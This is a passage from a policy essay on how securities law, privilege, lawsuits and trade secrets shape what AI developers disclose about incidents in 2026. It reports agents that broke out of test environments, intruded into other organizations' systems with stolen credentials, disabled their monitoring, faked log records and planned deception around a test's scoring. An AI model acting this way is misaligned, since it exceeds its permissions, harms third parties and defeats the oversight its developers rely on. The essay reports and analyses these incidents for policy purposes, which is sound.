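|---|---|---|---|
| Unisys | $4 million | Attacks were a hypothetical risk | Two intrusions in which hackers took gigabytes of data |
| Avaya | $1 million | Hackers had accessed a limited number of emails | Hackers had also accessed at least 145 files in its cloud storage |
| Check Point | $995,000 | Generic descriptions of intrusions and their risks | It knew that hackers had got into its own systems |
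| Mimecast | $990,000 | Hackers had attacked it | What kind of code they took and how many encrypted credentials they accessed |

The SEC brought these cases under older rules against misleading investors, because the companies made the statements before the 2023 rule existed. Those older rules still apply to whatever a company chooses to publish, including anything a publicly traded AI developer tells investors about its models.

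Unisys is the simplest case, since a company that calls a danger hypothetical after it has happened is misleading its readers. The Avaya and Mimecast cases are more troubling for anyone who hopes to encourage candor, because both companies announced the attack and gave some details, and the SEC penalized them for what they omitted. Two of the five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented. They accused the SEC of second-guessing victims of a crime and argued that it was treating details of the attacks as important when investors needed to know about the impact.

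A lawyer could conclude from the settlements that a company should disclose everything that qualifies a reassuring statement or, conversely, that it should make as few specific statements as possible, although Check Point's penalty suggests that being vague does not always protect a company. The penalties totaled about $7 million, so they are unlikely to have changed a large company's behavior much.

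In October 2023, the SEC brought a more ambitious case against SolarWinds itself and its head of security, Timothy Brown. It alleged that SolarWinds had praised its security in public while employees described serious weaknesses in internal messages and presentations. In July 2024, a federal judge dismissed most of the case, including the claims about the filings in which SolarWinds first announced the hack. He found that those claims relied on hindsight and speculation. He let the SEC pursue its claims about a security statement that SolarWinds had posted on its website before it discovered the hack. In November 2025, the SEC dropped the remaining claims.

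The July ruling gives some protection to a company that publishes an early account in good faith and later turns out to have missed something. That would help an AI developer in Anthropic's position in July 2026, when it published an explanation that its own experiments later contradicted. But the lawsuit may also have given engineers at other companies reason to put less in writing, because the SEC's best evidence came from employees who had written frankly about problems, and it sued one of the people responsible for fixing them. AI developers depend on this kind of internal candor. For example, the OpenAI staff who saw agents using a message board in May 2026 could only have prevented the later attack by reporting it clearly.

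### What investors punish

The fines matter less than share prices. In their 2018 paper *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne compared cyberattacks that companies disclosed with attacks that companies withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share values fell by about 0.7 percent in the month a company disclosed an attack, and by about 3.6 percent in the month an outsider exposed one.

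The study concludes that managers disclose minor attacks and withhold severe ones, as Dye's model predicts. It estimates that they disclose an attack only when investors already believe there is about a 40 percent chance that one has happened. Part of the difference may instead arise because investors punish the concealment as well as the attack. The study could not include attacks that companies successfully withheld, so it cannot give the total share that they hide.

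Suppose an incident would lower a company's value by 0.7 percent if the company disclosed it and by 3.6 percent if someone else did. A manager who cared only about the share price would stay silent if the chance of exposure were below about 19 percent, because 19 percent of 3.6 is roughly 0.7. On these figures, silence would have been worse than disclosure for OpenAI's value in July 2026, because Hugging Face could already trace the attack to OpenAI, but it might have been better for Anthropic's.

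*Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks on target firms* (2021), by Shinichi Kamiya and colleagues, examines which attacks hurt shareholders. When hackers took customers' personal financial information, share prices fell by about 1 percent over three days, and shareholders lost far more than the attack's direct costs. The loss was greater when the attack slowed the company's sales growth. Attacks that did not expose this kind of information had no clear effect on share prices.

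After an attack, the affected companies strengthened their risk management and reduced their executives' incentives to take risks. Share prices also fell at other companies in the same industry, presumably because investors inferred that those companies had similar weaknesses. That reaction gives AI developers a reason to want their rivals' incidents explained well. If customers know that a model broke into a system because its developer trained it with a faulty reward, they have less reason to suspect other developers' models.

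Together, these findings suggest that investors punish a company heavily for losing customers' card numbers but hardly at all for many other failures. Most of the AI incidents of 2026 were of the second kind. The Philadelphia police lost time on a false tip and the State Department received 20 useless forms, but neither event gave customers much reason to stop paying for Claude.

### Mine safety in financial reports

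The best evidence that investor disclosure can make an industry safer comes from mining. In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 people. A few months later, Congress required public companies that own US mines to disclose each mine's safety record in their financial reports, including citations from federal inspectors, proposed penalties and deaths.

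Nearly all of this information was already on a government website, so any effect of the law had to come from where the information appeared. To look for an effect, *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen et al., 2017) compared mines owned by companies that file reports with the SEC and mines owned by companies that do not, before and after the law.

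Citations fell by 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent in the mines covered by the law, relative to other mines. Labor productivity fell by about 0.9 percent, which suggests that the companies achieved the improvement by working more slowly or spending time on safety. The study also found evidence that more people became aware of the records once they appeared in financial reports, and that pressure from investors could explain at least some of the effect.

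The study has some weaknesses. Upper Big Branch belonged to a public company, so inspectors, journalists and executives may have paid more attention to public companies' mines after the disaster even without the disclosure rules. Mine operators also report injuries themselves, and a company under pressure might report fewer of them. Underreporting is a less likely explanation for the fall in citations, because federal inspectors issue them.

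The result applies only partly to AI. Mines have had inspectors for decades, and a citation means roughly the same thing at every mine, so investors can compare one company's record with another's. AI developers have no inspectors, and each decides what counts as an incident. If annual reports had to include a count of known incidents, the companies that search hardest for them would look worst.

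Still, the study weakens the objection that securities disclosure is pointless when a company has already published the information elsewhere. Anthropic's filing shows how such disclosure can work for AI.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential shareholders, on October 26, 2026. Its shares began trading on November 19 and opened 34 percent above the offering price, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the company raised $81.3 billion in the offering, more than any company before it.

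*Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) summarizes the prospectus's account of model incidents. Four models left their test environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions lasting between 10 and 34 hours. The stated cause was an internet connection left open by mistake. While working on a task that could not be completed, an early version of one model found a stored password and used it to take administrator control of another organization's system. It then gathered more credentials, changed settings and viewed one person's personal data. Anthropic told investors that it had notified everyone affected and had found no evidence of the models trying to evade human oversight or coordinate with one another.

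Almazora calls these failures "previously undisclosed," but they appear to be the four intrusions that Anthropic had described in its reports of July 30 and September 9. The article ran in InvestmentNews, a publication for financial advisers, many of whom probably don't read technical posts about alignment. As with the mines, information that was already public reached a new audience when it appeared in a financial document.

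This version explained less than the September report, at least as Almazora summarizes it. He mentions the open internet connection and the impossible task, but not the biased reasoning and recklessness that Anthropic's researchers had found by then. An investor who read only his article would mainly see a testing error, which is close to the explanation Anthropic had withdrawn.

The prospectus also discloses consequences that matter directly to investors. Anthropic suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training environments. Separately, it delayed a stage of training its next major model by more than a month while it improved its protection against theft. It warned that similar pauses could delay revenue and help competitors. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) put the pause and the four models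 in the same headline, although the delay was a response to the risk of theft, not to the intrusions.

Much of the rest is about what could happen in the future. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention." Anthropic also said that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that it might become less able to measure how well aligned they are. *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (Associated Press, 2026) highlights a warning that the models could develop too quickly for Anthropic to put adequate safety measures in place.

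Anthropic had a legal reason to include the past incidents alongside these warnings. Unisys had paid $4 million for describing something as hypothetical when it had already happened to the company. If Anthropic's prospectus had warned of agents acting beyond their limits without mentioning that four models had done so, Anthropic would have made the same mistake in a document that shareholders can sue over.

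The risk section of Anthropic's IPO prospectus runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). It would take almost five hours to read at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute. Such length protects the company in court, but it makes any one incident easier to miss.

Readers disagreed about how candid Anthropic's S-1 was. Nolan called it perhaps the wildest set of risk disclosures ever from a company going public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected that Anthropic had downplayed the danger "quite a lot" and treated alignment problems mostly as ordinary ones. Both descriptions can be accurate, because Anthropic used extreme language for what AI might do to humanity and much calmer language for what its own models had already done.

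### When an AI incident would be material

Now that Anthropic is public, its next incident could require an 8-K, but two conditions make this unlikely for incidents like those of 2026.

The SEC defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorized event on or through a company's own information systems that endangers those systems or the information in them. Google has said that its Gemini model hacked three other companies, according to The Irish Times. Those intrusions endangered the other companies' systems and not Google's, so its parent company, Alphabet, could argue that it had no cybersecurity incident to report. The definition better fits an agent that attacks its own developer. If OpenAI had been a public company in July 2026, the agents' takeover of its package service would probably have counted, but the more harmful attack on Hugging Face might not have.

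The second condition is materiality, which depends on the size of the company. If an incident reveals a 1 percent chance that a model will cause its developer a $50 billion loss, the expected loss is $500 million. For a developer worth $5 billion, that is 10 percent of its value and almost certainly material. For one worth $1 trillion, it is 0.05 percent, less than its share price might move in an ordinary morning. Courts and the SEC also consider factors other than the amount, so the larger developer could not rely on this arithmetic alone. But the largest developers, which tend to have the most capable models, would have the strongest argument for not disclosing such an incident.

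An incident at Anthropic would be more likely to be material if it led the company to withdraw a major model, pause training for a long time, or lose important customers. A regulator's investigation could also make it material. Evidence that contradicts what Anthropic has told investors about its safety work could do the same, because many customers choose the company partly for its reputation on safety. The false police tip would probably not qualify by itself. A series of such cases might qualify if it showed that Anthropic could not control its agents well enough to sell them to cautious businesses. Near misses often let a company learn with the least harm, but they would rarely be material because they cost the company little.

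Some developers are not subject to the SEC's full disclosure rules. Alphabet and Meta have been public for years, and SpaceX, which owns the maker of Grok, went public in June 2026, but OpenAI is still private. Strauss and colleagues note that private companies must obey the SEC's rules against fraud but are exempt from continuing disclosure. They blame the 2012 JOBS Act, which raised the number of shareholders at which a company must register with the SEC from 500 to either 2,000 in total or 500 who do not qualify as wealthy or experienced investors. An investment vehicle that pools money from many people can count as one shareholder, so a company can raise billions of dollars without reaching either threshold.

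Even in public companies, investors may have little power to demand better safety. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's founders control a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial interest can choose most of the board. Ordinary shareholders who dislike how Anthropic handles an incident can sell their shares, but they cannot replace the management. This arrangement could be good for safety, since it also prevents shareholders from pressing the company to weaken it.

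### A separate heading for AI incidents

Strauss and colleagues want the SEC to fill the gap in two steps. The SEC would first publish guidance on which AI incidents are material, with examples such as systemic model failures, major outages, errors that require a company to compensate or help many customers, and significant changes to safety guardrails. It would then add an AI heading to the 8-K, modeled on Item 1.05, and give companies' annual reports a section on AI risks.

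To show the need for this, they collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings that 1,741 companies made between November 2022 and September 2025. Alphabet made only nine of them. Most of the filings were about business deals and financial results, and safety rarely came up. A language model classified two-thirds of the filings it could assess as positive in tone. Companies evidently use the form much more to advertise their AI plans than to admit failures. But the count does not show how many failures they should have reported, because a company with no material incidents would look the same as one that hid several.

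An AI heading would remove the argument over whether an agent's attack on someone else is a "cybersecurity incident." Guidance could list warning signs that should make a company's lawyers consider filing, and the proposal includes some specific to AI, such as a rise in the rate of harmful outputs. But a company would still have to file only when an event meaningfully affected its operations, customers, legal compliance or financial results. OpenAI's two-week training pause in August 2026 would have been a strong candidate for filing. The escape of its agents onto the internet in May was a better warning, but it would not have been a strong candidate.

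The proposal presents its reliance on materiality as a strength. Investors, courts and boards already understand the term, while thresholds based on a model's abilities or training compute are somewhat arbitrary. The proposal would also cover companies that use AI without developing it, such as a bank whose model misprices loans. This approach is sensible for failures that mainly harm the company and its customers.

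Securities disclosure works much less well for dangers to the public than for dangers to investors. The State of AI, a site that covers the industry, objects that securities law "assumes the worst outcome is financial." Investors care about harm to the public only as far as the company will have to pay for it, through lost sales, fines or lawsuits. Where the law makes the company pay in full, investors and the public have nearly the same concerns. Their concerns diverge where victims cannot sue or never learn which model harmed them.

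The interests of shareholders and the public also diverge when the harm is very large, because shareholders cannot lose more than they invested. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage, its shareholders would lose at most a tenth of that, and a purely financial assessment of the risk would leave out the rest. Insurance might not cover the difference. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

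Congress avoided this problem with the mines by listing the violations, orders and deaths that owners had to report, whether or not they would matter to a reasonable investor. Owners also had four business days to file an 8-K when an inspector found an imminent danger. A similar list for AI could include an agent leaving its test environment or entering another organization's systems. A company would have to report such an event even if it cost shareholders nothing.

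## Lawsuits, legal privilege and trade secrets

Breach notification laws and the SEC's rule both let a company disclose an incident without explaining its cause. Companies have a legal reason to leave the cause out, because injured people can learn whom to sue from a notice, but a causal account can also give them much of their evidence.

McGregor started the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of AI failures, in 2018, hoping that companies would contribute records of what had gone wrong, but they mostly have not. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) attributes this to fear of lawsuits, because a detailed and honest account of a failure is what a plaintiff's lawyer wants to find. Many companies instead collect user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without the labels "harm" or "incident."

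### When a company can keep its own investigation secret

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand the other's relevant documents before trial, a process called discovery. Legal privilege is the main exception. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, and the "work product" rule protects documents that a party prepared because of an actual or expected lawsuit. Neither protects the underlying facts, so if an engineer ignored an alert, the other side can question the engineer about it under oath, even if the engineer has told a lawyer. But the other side first has to know which engineer to ask, which they could learn from a good incident report.

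After a serious hack, companies usually hire a forensic firm to find out what happened. If the company's lawyers hire the firm, the company can argue that the report was written for the lawyers and is therefore privileged. Four US federal court rulings show when this argument succeeds.

Hackers stole data on about 40 million payment cards from the retailer Target in late 2013. Target ran two investigations, both staffed by Verizon. One was an ordinary inquiry for Target and the card companies, and the other helped Target's lawyers prepare for lawsuits. In 2015, a judge let Target withhold nearly everything from the lawyers' inquiry, partly because the plaintiffs could learn how the breach happened from the ordinary one.

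Capital One lost a similar argument in 2020, after a hacker took data on about 100 million Americans. The bank already had a contract with the forensic firm Mandiant. After the breach, its outside lawyers signed a new agreement for much the same work, but with Mandiant reporting to them. Capital One first paid for the work from money it had labeled a business expense, and it gave the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its auditor. The court decided that Capital One would have commissioned a similar report even if a lawsuit had been unlikely, and ordered the bank to give the report to the plaintiffs.

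The law firm Clark Hill said it had copied Target's arrangement after hackers stole a client's information. In 2021, a judge found that the supposed ordinary investigation had produced no report, so the lawyers' report was the only full record of the breach. Clark Hill had also shared that report with its IT staff and the FBI, and it included pages of advice on improving the firm's security. The judge ordered the firm to hand it over. The convenience store chain Rutter's also lost later that year. Its lawyers had hired investigators to find out whether a breach had occurred, and the judge reasoned that the company could hardly have been preparing for a lawsuit over a breach it did not yet know about.

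These are trial court decisions, so other judges don't have to follow them. But a cautious lawyer would conclude that a report is safest if few people read it and it doesn't explain how to fix the problem.

The rulings also make it legally risky to follow the federal guidance on AI incidents, which recommends that developers routinely analyze root causes and write after-action reports. A company that writes such a report after every incident would have written it without a lawsuit, so a court following the Capital One ruling would probably order the company to hand it over. A developer can avoid this by ignoring the guidance or by putting its lawyers in charge of the analysis. A legal duty to publish would make putting lawyers in charge much less useful, because the company would have to write a public account of the causes anyway. It could still run a separate inquiry for its lawyers, as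 Target did.

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack looks somewhat like Target's. CrowdStrike assisted OpenAI's lawyers, while OpenAI's technical report and METR's study were made public. If a plaintiff demands CrowdStrike's findings, OpenAI can argue that the two published documents cover its ordinary investigation. No court is known to have ruled on whether a developer's analysis of its model's behavior is privileged.

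### What lawyers keep out of writing

In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods examined how companies try to keep these reports secret. They conducted a survey and interviewed more than 60 people, including lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators.

They found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements to the client's security. Lawyers also limited direct contact between the investigators and the client's staff, chose forensic firms that didn't know the client's network well, and tightly restricted who could see the conclusions. Sometimes they asked for no written report at all. Most of these habits make sense given the rulings, since Clark Hill's report contained recommendations, and Capital One had used its regular contractor and circulated the results.

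The people responsible for repairing a network may therefore get only a spoken summary of how the hackers got in. Insurers also lose information that could show which defenses work. *Lessons Lost* (2023), a related paper by the same three researchers and Rainer Böhme, found that lawyers can slow the response to a hack by adding contracts and extra steps to communication.

Interviews can show that these practices exist but not how many later breaches they caused. Some investigators may also resent taking orders from lawyers and exaggerate the damage. Privilege also has a benefit, because a company that expects to hand over every finding may look less hard for the cause. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods would protect an investigation's confidentiality whether or not a lawyer ran it. In return, the company would have to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis.

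McGregor recommends almost the opposite. He advises companies to collect incident records internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing liability. This is better than collecting nothing, but the engineers may get a rule without the reason for it. For example, they may be told to stop agents from sharing a package service, but not that agents used it to cheat on impossible tasks. If they knew the reason, they could also remove those tasks and look for other ways the agents might cooperate.

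Secrecy within the company would probably do more damage in AI than in ordinary cybersecurity. A security team can patch a server without knowing much about the attack, but finding out why a model misbehaved can take many experiments. Researchers can't run those experiments if only the lawyers and a few executives know what the agents did.

### The law protects repairs more than explanations

US law encourages companies to fix what went wrong. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff can't use a later repair to prove that the defendant was negligent or that its product was defective. Without this rule, a shop that put a handrail on its stairs after a customer fell would be helping the customer's case. A plaintiff can still use the repair as evidence for some other purposes, such as showing that the shop could have installed a handrail if the shop denies it.

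But the rule protects the repair and not necessarily the analysis that led to it. In a 1986 case over a helicopter crash, a federal appeals court declined to extend the rule to a stress test that the manufacturer, Bell, carried out afterward. Courts have not been entirely consistent about this. The rule also limits only what a plaintiff can use as evidence, so a company may still have to hand over documents about its repairs during discovery.

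If somebody sued OpenAI for negligence in federal court over the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's decision to monitor all its training runs would probably be protected as a repair. But its published estimate that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach is an analysis, so the plaintiff could try to use it as evidence that OpenAI could have stopped the attack. The plaintiff would also much rather quote the "should have" in OpenAI's summary of the missed early signals than the "could have" in its technical report, because "should have" comes close to admitting negligence.

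A company therefore takes less legal risk by fixing a fault than by publishing why the fix was needed. This discourages companies from publishing, which is a problem if other developers need the explanation to avoid the same fault.

### How OpenAI's opponents used its explanations

The first legal demands over the Hugging Face attack came 13 days after OpenAI's admission. In a letter dated August 3, Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird and 14 other state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve evidence and to stop running the kind of test that had led to the attack (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They listed 11 categories of records and quoted OpenAI's July post in three of them. Another category covered any internal investigation or public statements about the attack.

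The attorneys general also repeated the developer's early guess that the agents were trying to steal an answer key. They could not have known that this explanation was incomplete, as METR later found, but the case shows how a developer's guess can get into legal documents before anyone corrects it.

In *AI Gone Rogue*, an alert also dated August 3, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), lawyers in private practice, asked whether a company could be liable under the main federal hacking law for what an autonomous agent does. They discussed the intrusions that Anthropic had voluntarily disclosed four days earlier.

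Alabama went further later that month. Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) defined the incident under investigation partly as whatever OpenAI had described in its July post. It asked for the name of every employee who had raised a concern about the safety of model testing, and for related documents, including drafts. If OpenAI withheld anything as privileged, it had to list each document's author, recipients and subject. Such requests make it easier for investigators to find employees who wrote down warnings, which is good for accountability but may make other employees less willing to put warnings in writing.

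On September 29, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in a California state court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST drew much of its account of the attack from OpenAI's technical report and METR's study. LASST quoted OpenAI's statement that the agents had gained high-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers in "under 13 hours." It also used METR's finding that some agents knew their conduct was unethical.

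LASST used the root cause of the attack, as well as the facts, in its case against OpenAI. According to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), LASST argued that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law partly by turning off safeguards and giving agents tasks they couldn't solve as intended. In its August report, OpenAI had named impossible tasks as a cause of the attack.

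The law applies to someone who accesses a computer "knowingly" and without permission, so LASST has to connect the agents' conduct to what people at OpenAI knew. It alleges that employees or officers either knew or were willfully blind. A California law that took effect in January 2026 bars the defense that the agents acted on their own. The dates when staff saw the agents' message board could therefore be important, and OpenAI published them itself.

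LASST may still lose for reasons unrelated to OpenAI's candor. To sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law, it has to show that OpenAI injured it, and it cites the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and others about the attack. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that the obvious plaintiff was Hugging Face, which had not sued. LASST wants an injunction and its legal fees but no damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit."

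### California's complaint

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, does not have to show an injury of his own to sue. He sued OpenAI on November 16, four days after White House officials urged federal agencies to go easier on companies that report cyber incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and creating a public nuisance.

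Bonta relies on OpenAI's disclosures while criticizing them as "self-serving." He uses OpenAI's account of when it realized its agents were responsible as evidence of poor monitoring. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents had disabled their monitoring, and an OpenAI research report that found more capable models are harder to supervise. If lawyers can use a developer's safety research to show that it knew about a danger, the developer has a reason to publish less of it.

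But much of the case is about what OpenAI did not disclose. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If both numbers cover the same kind of incident, OpenAI had publicly disclosed at most a third of them. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as an accusation of obstruction.

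OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has found. He pointed to the company's detailed reports and said it had cooperated with the attorney general. No court has decided who is right. Both descriptions could be partly accurate, because a company can publish a great deal about one incident and still withhold most of the others.

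Bonta wants OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from the alleged violations, and pay up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. With two defendants, 80 violations would cost at most $400,000. But the possible cost to OpenAI is extremely uncertain, because a court might count each misleading statement instead of each incident. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations.

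By September 30, the FTC had confirmed it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, according to Bot Mutiny. The agency subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations and reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reported that the FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and had sent similar demands to people at other AI companies. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs. The public can't yet tell how much the FTC's questions depend on what the companies published voluntarily.

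### How much did the explanations cost OpenAI?

OpenAI would probably have faced legal action even if it had explained very little. Hugging Face had evidence pointing to OpenAI, and the attorneys general also quoted Hugging Face's report and news stories based on anonymous sources. OpenAI's detailed explanations came later and made it easier for LASST to describe the attack and its causes. They may also have saved OpenAI money, for instance by reassuring customers, but nobody has measured either effect.

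The chatbot lawsuits don't show whether public explanations lead to litigation either. In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven suits in California on behalf of people harmed by ChatGPT, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). They alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. Six months earlier, OpenAI had admitted in a post that it launched an update to GPT-4o despite some testers' doubts. The suits focus on the model's original release, about a year before that update, so they might have been filed even without the post, though its admission sounds damaging.

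OpenAI published its technical report 23 days after the letter from the attorneys general and continued to disclose incidents after LASST sued, but the legal threats may still have affected what it wrote. It gave the least detail about why staff dismissed the early warnings, which is also the subject most likely to help someone prove what the company knew. Legal caution would explain the lack of detail, but so would the review of those decisions, which OpenAI said was still under way. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without OpenAI's drafts and its lawyers' comments, which are probably privileged.

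### What rivals could learn

Apart from the risk of lawsuits, developers have commercial reasons to keep some causes secret. In many industries, a company can admit that a part broke without revealing how it makes the rest of the product. This is harder in AI because the training that causes misbehavior may also make a model useful. For example, the persistence and teamwork that OpenAI trained into its research model contributed to the attack, and a rival that wants agents to finish week-long projects would want to know how OpenAI trained for those traits.

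An explanation can reveal what data a developer used, what it rewarded in training, and what its unreleased models can do. Developers have still published some of this information, as OpenAI did for the goblins and GPT-4o's flattery, and Google did for its accidental penalty. But OpenAI had already dropped the Nerdy personality and the GPT-4o update, and Google never used the affected run in a product. Such details help rivals less than the recipe for a model still in use, so some of the competitive harm from disclosure should shrink with time.

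METR's study omits information that OpenAI considered too valuable to publish, including details about how OpenAI trained and used the research model and some figures related to the extreme length of the agents' transcripts. OpenAI also removed the second half of a name that one agent had given itself, leaving PHASEONE, and METR put "[big]" in place of the missing part. METR doesn't explain why part of a name was intellectual property, although "[big]" suggests that the missing part contained a large number.

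| Detail | What METR could publish | What readers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' written reasoning | 30 direct excerpts, with others paraphrased | Some exact wording |
| Length of the transcripts | A general description | Figures for comparing these runs with other developers' runs |
| An agent's chosen name | The first half | Very little |
| How agents faked records | An explanation of the method | Nothing important, according to METR |
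| Training and use of the research model | A partial description | Details that could help explain where the behavior came from |

The cuts made little difference to readers who wanted to know what the agents did and why they said they did it. Paraphrases are less convincing than quotations, because readers have to trust METR's reading of the original text, but the main findings don't depend on a few sentences. OpenAI has a plausible commercial reason for the limit. When it released its first reasoning model in 2024, it listed competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding the model's raw reasoning, which rivals could use to train their own models.

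The redactions matter more to a developer checking whether its own models could do the same thing. It can learn from the published reports that long reasoning and training for persistence increased the risk, but not how much of either is dangerous. Some of that information may not exist, since OpenAI did not report retraining the model without either. A regulator could ask for the redacted details in confidence. Companies have less competitive reason to withhold them from a regulator that can protect trade secrets, although they may worry about leaks and about officials who later join a rival.

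At OpenAI's request, METR also made changes to its report that are not marked as redactions, including corrections and edits to structure, emphasis and tone. Most authors make such changes after receiving comments, and METR stands by its conclusions. But unlike a redacted number, a softened paragraph gives readers no sign that it was changed.

Companies may also challenge a publication duty in court. xAI has sued over a California law that requires AI developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training data, arguing that the law takes its trade secrets and forces it to speak. A trial court declined to block the law while the case continues, and xAI appealed, according to *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026). LASST, which supports the law, expects the ruling to directly affect California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

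Older cases suggest that the details of a mandate would matter. In a 1984 case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, which the government must pay for if it takes it. But the Court held that a company has no right to payment if it submits data knowing that the government may publish it. In 2002, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made public the ingredients of each brand of cigarettes. A rule requiring a developer to say that a reward encouraged cheating would be easier to defend than one requiring it to publish the reward itself.

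### What attackers could learn

Security is a stronger reason than competition to withhold some details, but usually for a shorter time. Describing a software flaw before anyone has fixed it invites attacks. Once a fix is available, the description helps other companies check their own systems, although those that haven't installed the fix remain at risk. Security researchers already give the software's maker a deadline, often 90 days, to fix a flaw before they publish it.

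Some weaknesses can't be patched quickly. If a developer explains what kind of message persuades its agents to ignore their limits, attackers can use such messages until the developer has retrained the model. Agents may also learn from what developers publish. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had read the paper on their test and planned their deception around the scoring system they thought it described. A very detailed account of how a developer's monitors work could help future agents evade them.

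The risk of helping attackers or rivals doesn't justify secrecy about the whole cause. METR explained that agents had faked records by running one command while appearing to run another, and a developer can use that fact to protect its logs. Developers can usually publish the type of failure, the conditions that produced it and the fix, while keeping a working exploit private. No study has measured whether published accounts of AI incidents have helped attackers or rivals. Both effects would be hard to trace, since companies also learn from each other's products and former employees.

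### Are candid companies punished more than silent ones?

The events of 2026 give this complaint some support. The known European requests for information went to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had published the most, and OpenAI's opponents based their cases partly on its own reports. Google waited about two months to disclose its model's intrusions and gave a much shorter explanation.

But OpenAI was also responsible for the most serious known attack, so it would have been an obvious target anyway. Anthropic is a better test of whether candor invites legal action, because it voluntarily disclosed intrusions that the victims had not noticed. It has faced questions from European regulators and the FTC, but no known state lawsuit like California's against OpenAI. California's complaint also partly alleges that OpenAI disclosed too little. With so few companies and such different incidents, nobody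 can yet estimate how much candor adds to a developer's legal risk.

Supporters of a mandate reply that the competitive disadvantage would disappear if every developer had to explain its serious incidents. Publishing an explanation would no longer make a company stand out, and each company would also learn from the others' explanations. This answers much of the complaint about competition, but the developer with the most advanced training methods would still have more to lose than a company trying to catch up, and foreign developers outside the law could read everyone's explanations without publishing their own.

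Requiring all developers to explain incidents does less to address the risk of lawsuits, because plaintiffs can use a compulsory explanation just as well as a voluntary one. It also wouldn't make companies equally good at finding incidents. Suppose two developers each have ten serious incidents in a year, and one searches its records thoroughly and finds eight while the other finds two. If both explain the incidents they know about, as required, the careful developer will publish four times as many failures for plaintiffs to use. To remove that disadvantage, the law would also have to set a minimum standard for searching and penalize companies that fall short.

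## Air accidents, hospital errors and driverless cars

Air accident investigators publish the causes of accidents, while breach notification and securities rules let companies leave causes out. Some hospitals explain their errors to the patients they injured. A US order requires companies to report crashes of driverless cars but not to explain what caused them, though it led to a well-documented case of a company giving its regulators an incomplete account.

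### Investigators who don't work for the company

After a plane crash in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) writes the official explanation, rather than the airline or the manufacturer. The NTSB is an independent federal agency with no power to regulate airlines. Its *The Investigative Process* describes how investigators collect evidence from the site, records and interviews, work out the sequence of events, and determine a "probable cause." The agency tries to finish within 12 to 24 months, publishes the result, and presses companies and regulators to adopt its recommendations.

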